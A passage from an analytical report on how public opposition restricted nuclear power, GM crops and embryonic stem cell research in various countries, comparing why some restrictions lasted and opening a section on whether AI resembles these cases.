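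A phase-out lasts longer once the plants have closed, even if voters regret it. Belgium and Sweden reversed theirs while some reactors were still running, so their governments could do it by extending a licence or removing a legal ban. Italy's government would have to rebuild its nuclear industry after more than 35 years without one.

### Countries that delayed nuclear power without banning it

After mass protests against a planned nuclear plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, François Mitterrand cancelled it following his election as president in 1981. France kept building elsewhere until nuclear power supplied about three quarters of its electricity. A 2015 law set a target of reducing that share to 50 percent by 2025, but the government admitted in 2017 that it could not meet the deadline, and parliament dropped the target in 2023. The main lasting concession to opponents was the closure of two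 reactors at Fessenheim, on the German border, in 2020.

In Britain, opponents of the Sizewell B reactor argued their case at a public inquiry that sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. Ministers approved the plant in 1987, and it started up in 1995. The country built no further reactor for more than twenty years, although no government had forbidden it.

American opponents won at individual sites. Officials in Suffolk County, New York, decided in 1983 that nobody could evacuate eastern Long Island safely and refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant. Federal rules required an evacuation plan. The owner finished the reactor for more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially. Voters in Sacramento closed their city utility's working reactor, Rancho Seco, in a 1989 referendum. California stopped approving new plants in 1976, pending a permanent federal solution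 for nuclear waste, and that moratorium was still in force nearly half a century later. These outcomes roughly match the stalemate Kitschelt described.

### Opinion after Fukushima

If policy depended on how far public opinion shifted, the countries that phased out nuclear power should be those where opinion shifted most. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed a poll of 23,331 people in 41 countries, taken in March and April 2011. Respondents gave their current view of nuclear power and the view they remembered holding before the accident. Average support fell from 51 to 46.5 percent. The declines ranged from 1 percentage point in Colombia to 19 in Iraq, and support in Spain barely changed.

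After Fukushima, support for nuclear power fell by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, but both countries kept building reactors. China suspended approvals for new plants and resumed them in late 2012. Latré and colleagues found that neither press freedom nor having nuclear plants explained how much opinion changed. Distance from Japan seemed to matter, but the effect disappeared when they excluded China, South Korea and Vietnam. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* similarly reports that fixed national characteristics explain little of the change, though dependence on nuclear electricity had some effect.

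The poll probably exaggerates the shift, because nobody had asked these people about nuclear power before the accident, and the poll reminded them of the disaster before asking what they used to think. Even so, the drop was modest in most places. Germany's policy changed so much because of its political parties and existing law, as well as the change in public opinion.

Germany has better data because a long-running panel survey was under way when the accident happened. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) compares the answers of 10,089 people in 2010 and 2011. About half gave their 2011 interview before March 11 and half afterwards, a nearly random split. The share who were "very concerned" about the environment, normally about 30 percent, rose by a fifth after the accident. Sympathy for the Greens increased by 1.7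 percentage points. In a separate poll, support for a complete phase-out rose from 62 percent in August 2010 to 71 percent three days after the accident, so most of that support predated it.

Concern fell again by about the same amount after the government announced its phase-out bill on May 30, as Wlezien's thermostat model would predict. However, it had started falling before the announcement, about six weeks after the accident, so fading attention probably explains some of the drop. Goebel and colleagues point to Switzerland, where concern rose and did not subside that year. But the Swiss government also announced in May 2011 that it would not replace its reactors, although it closed none at once, and this weakens the comparison. In the published version of the study, *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (2015), support for the Greens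 rose across Germany but only near reactors in Switzerland and Britain.

### Whether Chernobyl stopped reactor building

Formal phase-outs account for a small part of the worldwide slowdown in nuclear power. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, examined all 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They classed 15 as democracies, based on their political institutions in 1985, and 19 as other countries. The model is a before-and-after comparison:

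y = β × (after Chernobyl) + controls + country effect + error

Here y is the yearly change in a country's number of operating reactors. The country effect accounts for permanent differences between countries such as France and Finland, and β is the average change after 1986.

| Controls | β, democracies | β, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| Income per person | −1.19 | −0.28 |
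| Each country's own trend | −1.01 | −0.30 |

A β of −1.01 means the typical democracy added about one fewer reactor a year than its earlier trend would suggest. The decline in non-democracies was less than a third as large. An earlier version of the research, Qian (2023), *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the fall to longer construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

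Makarin and colleagues attribute part of the effect to lobbying. They matched oil, gas and coal companies' campaign donations to 37,203 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money, a pattern that did not exist before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. The donation figures cannot prove that money changed votes, since companies may have given more to members who were already turning against nuclear power. But they suggest that a rival industry helped turn public fear into policy, as Gilens and Page would expect.

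A serious weakness of the model is that it compares the years before 1986 with the years after, so β includes everything else that changed around that time. World oil prices collapsed in 1986. Growth in American electricity demand, about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis, had fallen by more than half. France had nearly finished its program and needed few additional plants. The democracies also had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, so their growth could fall by much more.

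### Opposition, cost overruns and cheap gas

Economic problems could stop some American nuclear projects even without public opposition. Utilities placed their last reactor orders of the twentieth century in 1978, before Three Mile Island and eight years before Chernobyl, and later cancelled them. High interest rates made reactors more expensive because they took a decade to build, while gas plants took about two years. Utilities had also ordered more capacity than their customers needed. Once shale drilling made gas cheap in the late 2000s, even some finished reactors lost money, and the owner of the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin closed it in 2013 because of low electricity prices.

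However, opposition can itself raise costs. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators who changed safety requirements while plants were under construction, in a process open to pressure from voters and interest groups. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) tests a related idea, that local opponents have more influence where regional and local governments hold more power. Decentralization raises the cost of building nuclear plants in democracies, and the effect is stronger in more democratic countries. For coal plants the effect is modest and varies little with how democratic the country is. This pattern fits the idea that local opponents make reactors more expensive, although the study measures decentralization rather than protest.

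Recent overruns are harder to blame on protesters. The French reactor at Flamanville took 17 years instead of five, largely because of defective welds and other construction faults, and its building cost rose from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, where opposition was mild, was about 14 years late. Two reactors in the US state of Georgia were initially estimated at $14 billion but cost more than $30 billion, and two South Carolina utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017. Builders in all these places had gone many years without finishing a reactor and were using new designs. Opposition may have contributed indirectly by keeping orders low in the 1980s and 1990s.

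The owners' behavior helps show whether politics or economics was responsible. German utilities wanted to keep running reactors they had largely paid for, and they sued when the government closed them. Austria's utilities had a finished plant ready for fuel. Politics clearly ended nuclear power in both countries. In the United States, utilities themselves cancelled most of the plants that never opened, so economics was probably the main cause, with opposition adding delay. Sweden closed some reactors for political reasons and others for economic ones.

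### The costs of closing reactors

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year, with deaths from air pollution accounting for more than 70 percent. The paper used hourly data and a machine-learning model to predict how German power plants would have operated if the country had not shut down reactors after Fukushima. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year. Together, these figures imply a value of about $8 million per life.

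Makarin and colleagues report that the version published in 2022 lowered the estimated social cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Even Jarvis and colleagues' largest estimates of the benefits, from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste, were far smaller than the original $12 billion. But several of the oldest reactors would have closed at around the same time anyway under the 2002 law, so the figures are a better estimate of the cost of abandoning nuclear power than of the cost the Fukushima reversal added to the earlier plan.

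Slower construction also reduced safety. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates instead of replacing them, and that such plants had more accidents. They also estimate that the post-Chernobyl slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, but this figure is much less certain. They warn against taking it literally, and the estimate assumes that Chernobyl caused the slowdown.

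### Who builds reactors now

Siemens, once a leading reactor manufacturer, and its subsidiary KWU built Germany's large reactors and supplied others abroad, including Zwentendorf. In 2001, a year after the phase-out agreement, Siemens merged its nuclear business into a French-led joint venture, keeping a 34 percent stake. It decided to leave that venture in 2009 and planned a partnership with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. In September 2011, after the Bundestag vote, Siemens' chief executive announced that the company would stop building nuclear plants. It continued to sell equipment, such as steam turbines, that conventional power stations also use.

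Russian and Chinese companies now dominate reactor construction. By the International Energy Agency's count, 25 of the 52 reactors begun worldwide between 2017 and 2024 used Chinese designs, and 23 used Russian ones. Russia's Rosatom is by far the largest exporter, with about 20 reactors under construction abroad in 2025, in countries such as Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India. It can offer the plant, the fuel and a state loan in one package. Moscow agreed to lend Egypt $25 billion for the country's first nuclear plant, about 85 percent of the cost. Chinese companies build mostly at home, and Pakistan is the only foreign country with finished Chinese power reactors. Steady domestic orders let Chinese companies repeat the same designs with experienced crews. Makarin and colleagues estimate that a recent Chinese reactor takes four to six years to build and costs $2 billion.

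Democracies still compete to export reactors. South Korea won a contract for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and had all of them running by 2024. President Moon Jae-in announced a phase-out at home in 2017, but a panel of 471 citizens favored finishing two reactors already under construction, and his government resumed work on them. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, abandoned the phase-out in 2022. In 2025, the Korean state company beat France's state utility, EDF, to a contract for two reactors in the Czech Republic. The industry survived the five-year phase-out policy, perhaps because its factories and engineers always had work.

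Neither France nor the United States adopted a national phase-out, but reactor builders in both countries fell behind. France kept its reactors, its engineers and a government that wanted exports, but it went years without starting a plant at home and then had large overruns on the ones it sold. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 because of losses on the reactors it designed for Georgia and South Carolina. Long gaps between orders seem to have done more damage than phase-out laws, and many of those gaps began when electricity demand slowed in the 1970s.

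The phase-outs therefore caused only a small part of the shift to Russia and China. Their clearest effect was to push one capable supplier, Siemens, out of the business. Without Fukushima, Siemens would have had more reactors to service, but still no German customer for a new one, because even Merkel's pro-nuclear government had kept the ban on new plants in 2010. If Makarin and colleagues are right about Chernobyl, public opposition may have done more damage by discouraging orders across the democracies in the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody has separated that effect from those of cheap fuel and weak demand well enough to say how large it was.

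## Restrictions on genetic engineering and stem cells

Most nuclear phase-outs closed power stations or kept new ones from opening. Restrictions on genetic engineering and embryo research have affected research more directly. Scientists and seeds are also easier to move than reactors. The restrictions vary widely in scale. Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some gene experiments for about half a year, while the European Union has kept nearly all genetically modified crops out of its fields since the 1990s.

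### Cambridge's pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned into guidelines. The guidelines required stricter physical containment for riskier experiments, on a four-level scale from P1 to P4.

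Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. A local weekly ran an exposé, some Harvard biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci took up their cause, although no accident had occurred. On July 7, 1976, after two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It applied only to experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* explained at the time. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

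The council also asked a panel of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to recommend a policy. Cambridge Day describes seven members, none of whom had done biological research, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. (*From Controversy to Cure* puts the number at nine.) The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December, it unanimously recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with some added safeguards. The council wrote this advice into law in February 1977. Vellucci had wanted a two-year ban, but The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that he voted for the ordinance.

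The ordinance has lasted much longer than the moratorium. Cambridge's rules applied to everyone, whereas federal guidelines bound only laboratories that took federal money. The city also required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. When companies began arriving, the council extended the rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* describes councilors arguing in 1981 over who should pay to police private industry, and Vellucci worrying about red ants and fleas. The current version of the ordinance, Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), still provides for a city biosafety committee.

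Harvard lost time and at least one scientist, and other American laboratories benefited. According to Gizmodo, Tom Maniatis, then a young assistant professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor, New York, because of the controversy, and went on to develop important methods for isolating genes. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was competing with biologists in San Francisco to clone the insulin gene. In May 1977, three months after Cambridge passed its ordinance, the Californians announced that they had cloned the rat version. Gilbert's group lost months of work to the pause, although nobody can say whether it would otherwise have won.

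Cambridge nevertheless became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. Gilbert and Phillip Sharp of MIT helped found Biogen in 1978, and the company opened laboratories in the city in 1982. Some accounts credit the ordinance, which made the city's requirements clear to companies. A presentation to the American Public Health Association (2000) suggests a simpler reason: laboratories wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and many companies grew out of the two universities' biology departments. The archive entry for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* notes that the city councils of Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate the research in the 1970s. Both cities are now in leading biotechnology regions. Such local rules evidently did little lasting harm, whether or not they helped.

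### How the European Union stopped approving crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry inserted genes, often from another species, that typically let them survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Researchers in Ghent, Belgium, helped invent them, making some of the first GM plants in 1983, at about the same time as two American groups.

The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached European ports in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. GM food had nothing to do with the disease, but according to Pew Charitable Trusts, this and other food scares had shaken public confidence, and consumers became wary of GM products too. By December 1998 Jim Currie, the top environmental official at the European Commission (the EU's executive), was calling the GM dispute partly a "knock-on effect" of mad cow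 disease, European Sources Online reported. Protests had by then spread widely, and Murphy and Levidow's *Introduction* describes how they led large food retailers to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

The EU stopped approving GM crops without ever passing a law against them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorizations until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. The five held 30 of the 87 votes among national ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. Six more countries, including Germany, promised not to authorize any GM product until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment, according to edie's *EU*. The Commission had the legal power to approve a crop when ministers deadlocked, but for years it chose not to.

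The new labeling rules took effect in April 2004. The next month the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn from the Swiss company Syngenta, although most European consumers remained opposed, as DW's *Europe Lifts GM Food Ban Despite Public Opposition* (2004) reported. It was the first GM food the EU had approved since April 1998, and the approval covered only imports, not cultivation, according to CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop*. Sellers had to label the cans as GM, and supermarkets saw no profit in stocking food with that label, so very little of it reached the shelves.

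The United States, Canada and Argentina, all exporters of GM crops, had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. A WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that one had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade office's record of the case, the panel rejected most of the other complaints about the moratorium itself but found that several countries' national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, then agreed the next month to put the request on hold. The WTO could tell the EU to decide applications on time, but it could not make anyone plant the crops.

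The EU came to approve GM crops routinely for import but almost never for cultivation. By 2015 the only one European farmers could legally plant was MON810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban crops it had authorized, on grounds such as land use or social and economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions of two others did so, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* pointed out that this did not change what farmers planted, because none of the five countries that grew GM maize opted out. Officials had hoped that governments free to ban a crop at home would stop blocking it for others, but the EU approved no more GM crops for cultivation in the following decade.

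### Gene editing and the law of 2026

The restriction then spread to gene editing, which hardly existed when Europeans were protesting. Tools such as CRISPR, which researchers first described in 2012, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding a foreign gene. For decades breeders had used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the EU's 2001 directive on GM organisms exempted that practice. Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, went to court to argue that newer methods of causing mutations should not be exempt.

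The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, agreed in July 2018. *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), the court's summary of the judgment, explains that the exemption covers only techniques with a long safety record. The judges thought newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes and could produce new varieties far faster than conventional methods. A plant breeder who used CRISPR to make a mutation that radiation could also have caused therefore needed full GM approval. The ruling didn't require new public anger, because a lawsuit could rely on a law that earlier anger had helped to shape.

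Reversing this result took eight years. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on June 17, 2026. They divide edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants, which meet a test of equivalence to conventionally bred plants, are exempt from most of the GM rules. Category 2 plants stay under an adapted version of those rules, and member states may still ban their cultivation, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to EU regulation of GM organisms in three decades. But the law does not change the rules for crops with genes from unrelated species and, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti's *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, does not cover edited farm animals or microbes.

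According to the European Commission, the new law entered into force in July 2026 but applies only from July 17, 2028, so breeders must work under the old rules until then. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that Slovakia and a group led by a German organic plant-breeding association have sued to overturn the law. Even if the suits fail, edited plants will have spent ten years under the old rules, which many EU governments wanted to change.

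### The European seed industry

The German chemical company BASF spent about thirteen years getting EU approval for Amflora, a potato whose starch was meant for paper and glue. The Commission approved it in 2010, but farmers planted only small areas. In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science division from Limburgerhof, Germany, to North Carolina, stop developing crops meant only for Europe, and cut 140 European jobs. The company blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. But it kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent, and the cuts were small for a company with more than 100,000 employees.

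European companies later bought much of the industry. In 2018, the German company Bayer bought Monsanto, an American GM seed company, for about $63 billion. Competition authorities required Bayer to sell a large part of its own seed business, and BASF, also German, bought it. German companies therefore own some of the world's most important GM crops, while much of the research and nearly all of the planting happen in the Americas. Whether Europe lost its leadership depends on whether leadership is judged by where the work happens or by where the owners are.

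Little farming moved abroad, since Europeans went on growing conventional maize, potatoes and sugar beet. Europe also imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly GM and mostly for animal feed. American companies would probably have led the business anyway, because they had a huge home market of large farms growing the crops that companies modified first. The restrictions turned that advantage into near-total dominance of GM planting, at least relative to Europe.

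### Switzerland's repeated extensions

In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, about 56 percent of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in November 2005. It was supposed to end in 2010, but parliament has extended it five times, most recently in June 2025, to December 2030. The upper house passed that extension with no votes against and two abstentions, Swissinfo reports. A parliamentary committee had proposed only two more years, and the government asked for five.

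The moratorium is narrow. Researchers may run field trials and shops may sell imported GM food, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Few Swiss farmers want the crops, since their farms are small and they compete on quality more than price. Extending the ban therefore burdens almost nobody, while letting it lapse would force parliament to write permanent rules on a subject that could again go to a referendum. With the fourth extension, which ran to the end of 2025, parliament asked the government to propose separate rules for newer breeding methods, according to the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*. Disagreement over those methods has since become a reason to keep the older ban.

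Switzerland's large seed company, Syngenta, had its research and markets abroad and earned almost nothing from growing crops in Switzerland. The moratorium therefore had little to do with Syngenta's sale to the state-owned company ChemChina for $43 billion in 2017.

### How European rules reached Africa

Rivals can gain when a restriction drives activity out of a country, but other countries may also copy the restriction. Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist, argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that African governments had copied European restrictions on GM crops. When he wrote the book, South Africa was the only African country where farmers had grown GM crops commercially for any length of time.

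Paarlberg described trade as one of the channels. A government that allowed GM maize risked having European importers reject the country's other shipments or demand expensive proof that they contained no GM material. He also blamed European aid agencies, which paid for advice on drafting strict safety laws, and European campaign groups, which worked with African partners. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American maize as food aid because some of it was GM. Officials cited health, but they also feared that farmers would plant the grain and endanger exports to Europe.

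According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States made a similar argument in its first submission in the 2004 WTO proceedings. It argued that the European moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in GM products and impede research. This is weak evidence by itself, because the United States was a party to the dispute and had crops to sell.

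African governments also had their own reasons for caution, such as dependence on foreign companies for seed. Burkina Faso adopted GM cotton in 2008 and gave it up in 2016 because the fibers were too short to fetch a good price. Nigeria and Kenya have approved GM crops since 2018 without waiting for the EU to change its policy. European influence probably delayed African adoption, but it was one of several causes and weakened over time.

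If Paarlberg is right, a large importer that restricts a technology can lead its suppliers to hold back too, so its restraint is less unilateral than it looks. This effect was much stronger on poor countries that sold food to Europe than on the United States or Brazil, which had other customers and kept planting genetically engineered crops.

### The American limit on stem cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. Obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos a few days old, which many religious conservatives considered killing. Most polls found more support for the research than opposition, so this was not a broad backlash, but the opponents cared intensely and mattered to the Republican Party.

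On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal funding for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells), but not for creating or studying new ones. Congress had already barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. Private companies, charities and state governments could still pay for research that the federal government would not. Scientists who used both kinds of money had to keep separate laboratories, sometimes with duplicate equipment. Many of the approved lines turned out to be of little medical use because laboratories had grown them on mouse cells.

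California's voters responded to the federal limit in November 2004 by approving Proposition 71 with 59 percent of the vote. It authorized $3 billion in state borrowing for stem cell research and created an agency to distribute the money, though lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. Congress voted in 2006 and 2007 to relax the federal limit, but Bush vetoed both bills. The limit stayed in place for seven and a half years, until President Barack Obama lifted it in March 2009. California's agency continued its work, and in 2020 voters approved another $5.5 billion for it.

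### Estimates of the American loss

A drop in American papers after 2001 would not prove that the policy caused it, since science was growing faster in other countries anyway. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) therefore compared stem cells with RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching genes off. RNAi was just as fashionable and Americans had also pioneered it in 1998, but no government restricted it. Furman and colleagues counted the citations that 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNAi received each year from articles in the United States and elsewhere. They treated a citation as a sign that someone was building on the earlier work.

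In simplified form, they estimated this ratio:

effect = (US stem cell growth ÷ foreign stem cell growth) ÷ (US RNAi growth ÷ foreign RNAi growth)

Growth here is the number of citations after the policy divided by the number before it. Suppose American citations to the stem cell papers doubled and foreign ones quadrupled, while American and foreign citations to the RNAi papers both tripled. The effect would be (2 ÷ 4) ÷ (3 ÷ 3) = 0.5, so American stem cell research would be 50 percent below its expected level. The full model also adjusts for the age of each paper, the calendar year and how often a paper is normally cited.

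| Period | Shortfall in US stem cell research |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

American output was lowest in 2003, at only 40 percent of its expected level. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Elite universities could raise their own money. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, which opened in 2004, had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Researchers also worked with colleagues abroad, and papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001. The recovery began before most state money had arrived, so Proposition 71 can't have started it.

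The figure for 2001 is puzzling, because Bush announced his policy in August and most articles take at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues attributed the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration suspended the funding process that its predecessor had begun. If so, scientists cut back their work in the field before they knew the rules. When Furman and colleagues used adult and animal stem cell research as the comparison instead of RNAi, they found a clear shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They considered this a poor comparison, though, because scientists who gave up embryonic cells could easily switch to the other kinds.

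In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached a more reassuring conclusion, that the policy had no significant effect on total US output. They counted 1,847 articles on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and credited 34 percent to the United States and 8 percent to Britain, which came second. The US share was the same as in RNAi and slightly higher than in other stem cell research.

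The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 articles on human embryonic stem cells in the field's first five years, so even a severe American shortfall then would barely change a twelve-year total. Together, the studies suggest that the United States lost ground for about three years and regained most of it. Neither can show whether a discovery or a patent went to someone else during those years.

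Some rivals did gain. Israel and Singapore each produced 4 percent of the world's articles on human embryonic stem cells but only 1 percent of those on other stem cells. In other research that Vakili and colleagues cite, interviewees in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as an opportunity for their countries. Countries with tighter rules did much worse than the United States. Germany's share of articles on human embryonic stem cells was half its share of those on other stem cells, and Japan's was less than half. American researchers could look for another funder, but German law made it a crime to derive a new cell line.

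Japan's weak position did not last, because the science changed. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto reported that it had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, and the next year his group and Thomson's both did the same with human cells. Yamanaka has said he wanted to avoid using embryos. Japan's restrictions may have made that goal more attractive, though he would have had good scientific reasons to pursue it anywhere.

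### China's hesitation over GM food

China adopted GM crops before Europe rejected them. Its farmers were growing virus-resistant tobacco commercially by the early 1990s and insect-resistant cotton from 1997. In 2009 the agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two types of GM rice and one of maize, and commercial planting seemed close. But the ministry never gave seed companies the further permissions they needed to sell the seed. After the rice certificates expired in 2014, officials renewed them but still did not allow sales.

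The Chinese public had reasons to distrust food regulators. In 2008 about 300,000 infants fell ill because producers had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to milk. In 2012 it emerged that researchers had fed GM "golden rice" to schoolchildren in Hunan province without properly informing their parents, and the government dismissed three officials. A popular television presenter, Cui Yongyuan, campaigned against GM food, and rumors spread online that it was an American weapon. The large farming province of Heilongjiang banned GM crops from 2017, citing public opposition.

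Autocracies can hold back a technology too, at least in food, as China did with GM crops. Even without elections to worry about, Chinese officials feared unrest and blame. Leaders also worried that foreign companies owned the best seeds. In a 2013 speech, Xi Jinping told scientists to be bold in research but cautious in promoting GM crops, and warned against letting foreign companies take over the market. Cong Cao's *GMO China* (2018) describes how the global controversy over GM crops, including Europe's, made Chinese policy more cautious. It's hard to tell how long the ministry would have waited if the public had been indifferent and China had owned the patents.

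China limited the planting of GM crops but continued to research them. In 2008 the government began a program to develop new GM varieties, with a budget of about $3.5 billion, and its purchase of Syngenta through ChemChina brought it many patents and much expertise. China also kept importing GM soybeans for animal feed and cooking oil, with total soybean imports reaching about 100 million tonnes a year. When trade conflict with the United States made dependence on imports look dangerous, officials already had domestic GM crops to approve. In December 2023 they licensed 26 companies to produce or sell GM maize and soybean seed, fourteen years after the first certificates for GM staple grains.

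China's long delay on GM rice, the food that worried its public most, gave no rival a lead. No other country has grown GM rice on a large scale. The Philippines approved golden rice for planting in 2021, but a court halted planting in 2024.

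## Why some restrictions last, and whether AI is a similar case

Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law after 22 years. The European Union has kept nearly all GM crops out of its fields for longer than that, and Switzerland keeps renewing a GM moratorium that was originally due to end in 2010. Public opposition led to all three restrictions, so it can't by itself explain why only one ended. The table compares two restrictions that have lasted with two that governments reversed.

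| | Germany: nuclear exit | Belgium: nuclear exit | EU: GM crops | US: stem cell funding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Completed in 2023 | Repealed in 2025 | In force; looser rules for edited plants from 2028 | Lifted in 2009 |
| Available substitutes | Coal, imports, wind and solar | Gas and imports, both costly after 2022 | Conventional seed; imported GM feed | Private and state money; other stem cells |
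| Visibility of the cost of restraint | Low until 2022, then high | Low until 2022, then high | Low | High |
| Military value | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Existing users | Everyone used the power; few cared about its source | As in Germany | A few maize growers | A small number of laboratories |
| Industry lobby | Strong, but resigned to closure by 2022 | Owner wanted to leave nuclear power | Strong seed companies; food retailers on the other side | Universities, biotechnology firms, patients' groups |
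| Legal form | Statute with closing dates | Statute with closing dates | No planting without prior approval | Presidential decision |
| Veto points protecting it | Greens in the governing coalition, 2021–2025 | Few; a simple majority could repeal it | A minority of governments could block approvals | The president's veto, until the presidency changed hands |

Military value can't account for the different outcomes, because it was low in all four cases. The number of users can't account for them either. Nearly everyone in Germany and Belgium used nuclear power, and few people grew GM crops or studied stem cells, yet one restriction in each pair lasted and the other didn't. Lobbying doesn't explain much either. German utilities sued over the exit and still lost their reactors. Belgium reversed course although Engie, which runs its reactors, opposed keeping them open and preferred to invest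 in wind, solar, batteries and gas (Dell'Anna and Zaba, 2026, *Which EU countries could reverse their nuclear energy phaseouts?*). In April 2026 the Belgian government signed a letter of intent to buy Engie's nuclear operations in the country (Turki, 2026, *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants*).

The restrictions differ more clearly in whether people could see what they were missing. Europeans bought ordinary sweet corn instead of GM sweet corn and noticed no loss. American patients' groups, by contrast, told voters which diseases stem cells might cure, and the paralyzed actor Christopher Reeve and former first lady Nancy Reagan campaigned for the research. Substitutes matter largely because they hide the loss. Gas did this for Belgium until Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it expensive. Swissinfo also credits the EU's climate goals, which made low-carbon electricity harder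 to give up.

Germany is the exception, since most voters there thought the nuclear phase-out was a mistake by the time it was complete. But by then the operators were no longer prepared to continue. Belgium acted while it could still save some of its reactors, though it shut three in 2025, the year its parliament repealed the phase-out, according to figures from GRS, a German nuclear safety organization.

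Legal form affects how much effort a reversal takes. The EU's rule keeps a crop out of the fields if officials do nothing, while a new president could end the stem cell limit with just a signature. The Swiss GM moratorium expires unless parliament renews it, but it has survived five deadlines because it burdens almost nobody. The Swiss ban on new reactors has been less secure. Parliament voted to overturn it in June 2026 (Euronews, 2026), but the voters who approved the ban in a referendum have the final say on lifting it.

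Four cases are too few to test seven conditions properly, but they suggest that a restriction lasts if its downsides are hard to see or if undoing it takes more than a vote or a signature.

### Opposition that failed and technologies nobody built

Nuclear power and GM crops are also a biased sample, because people study them as examples of successful opposition. In an invented example, protesters campaign against 50 technologies and governments restrict five, all of which depend on large, fixed sites. If 30 of the other 45 also depend on large sites, governments restricted only one in seven of the technologies that have them. Studying only the five restricted technologies would therefore exaggerate how much large sites help opposition succeed. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) mentions both a failure, the Luddites' attacks on machinery, and a success, the opposition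 to nuclear power.

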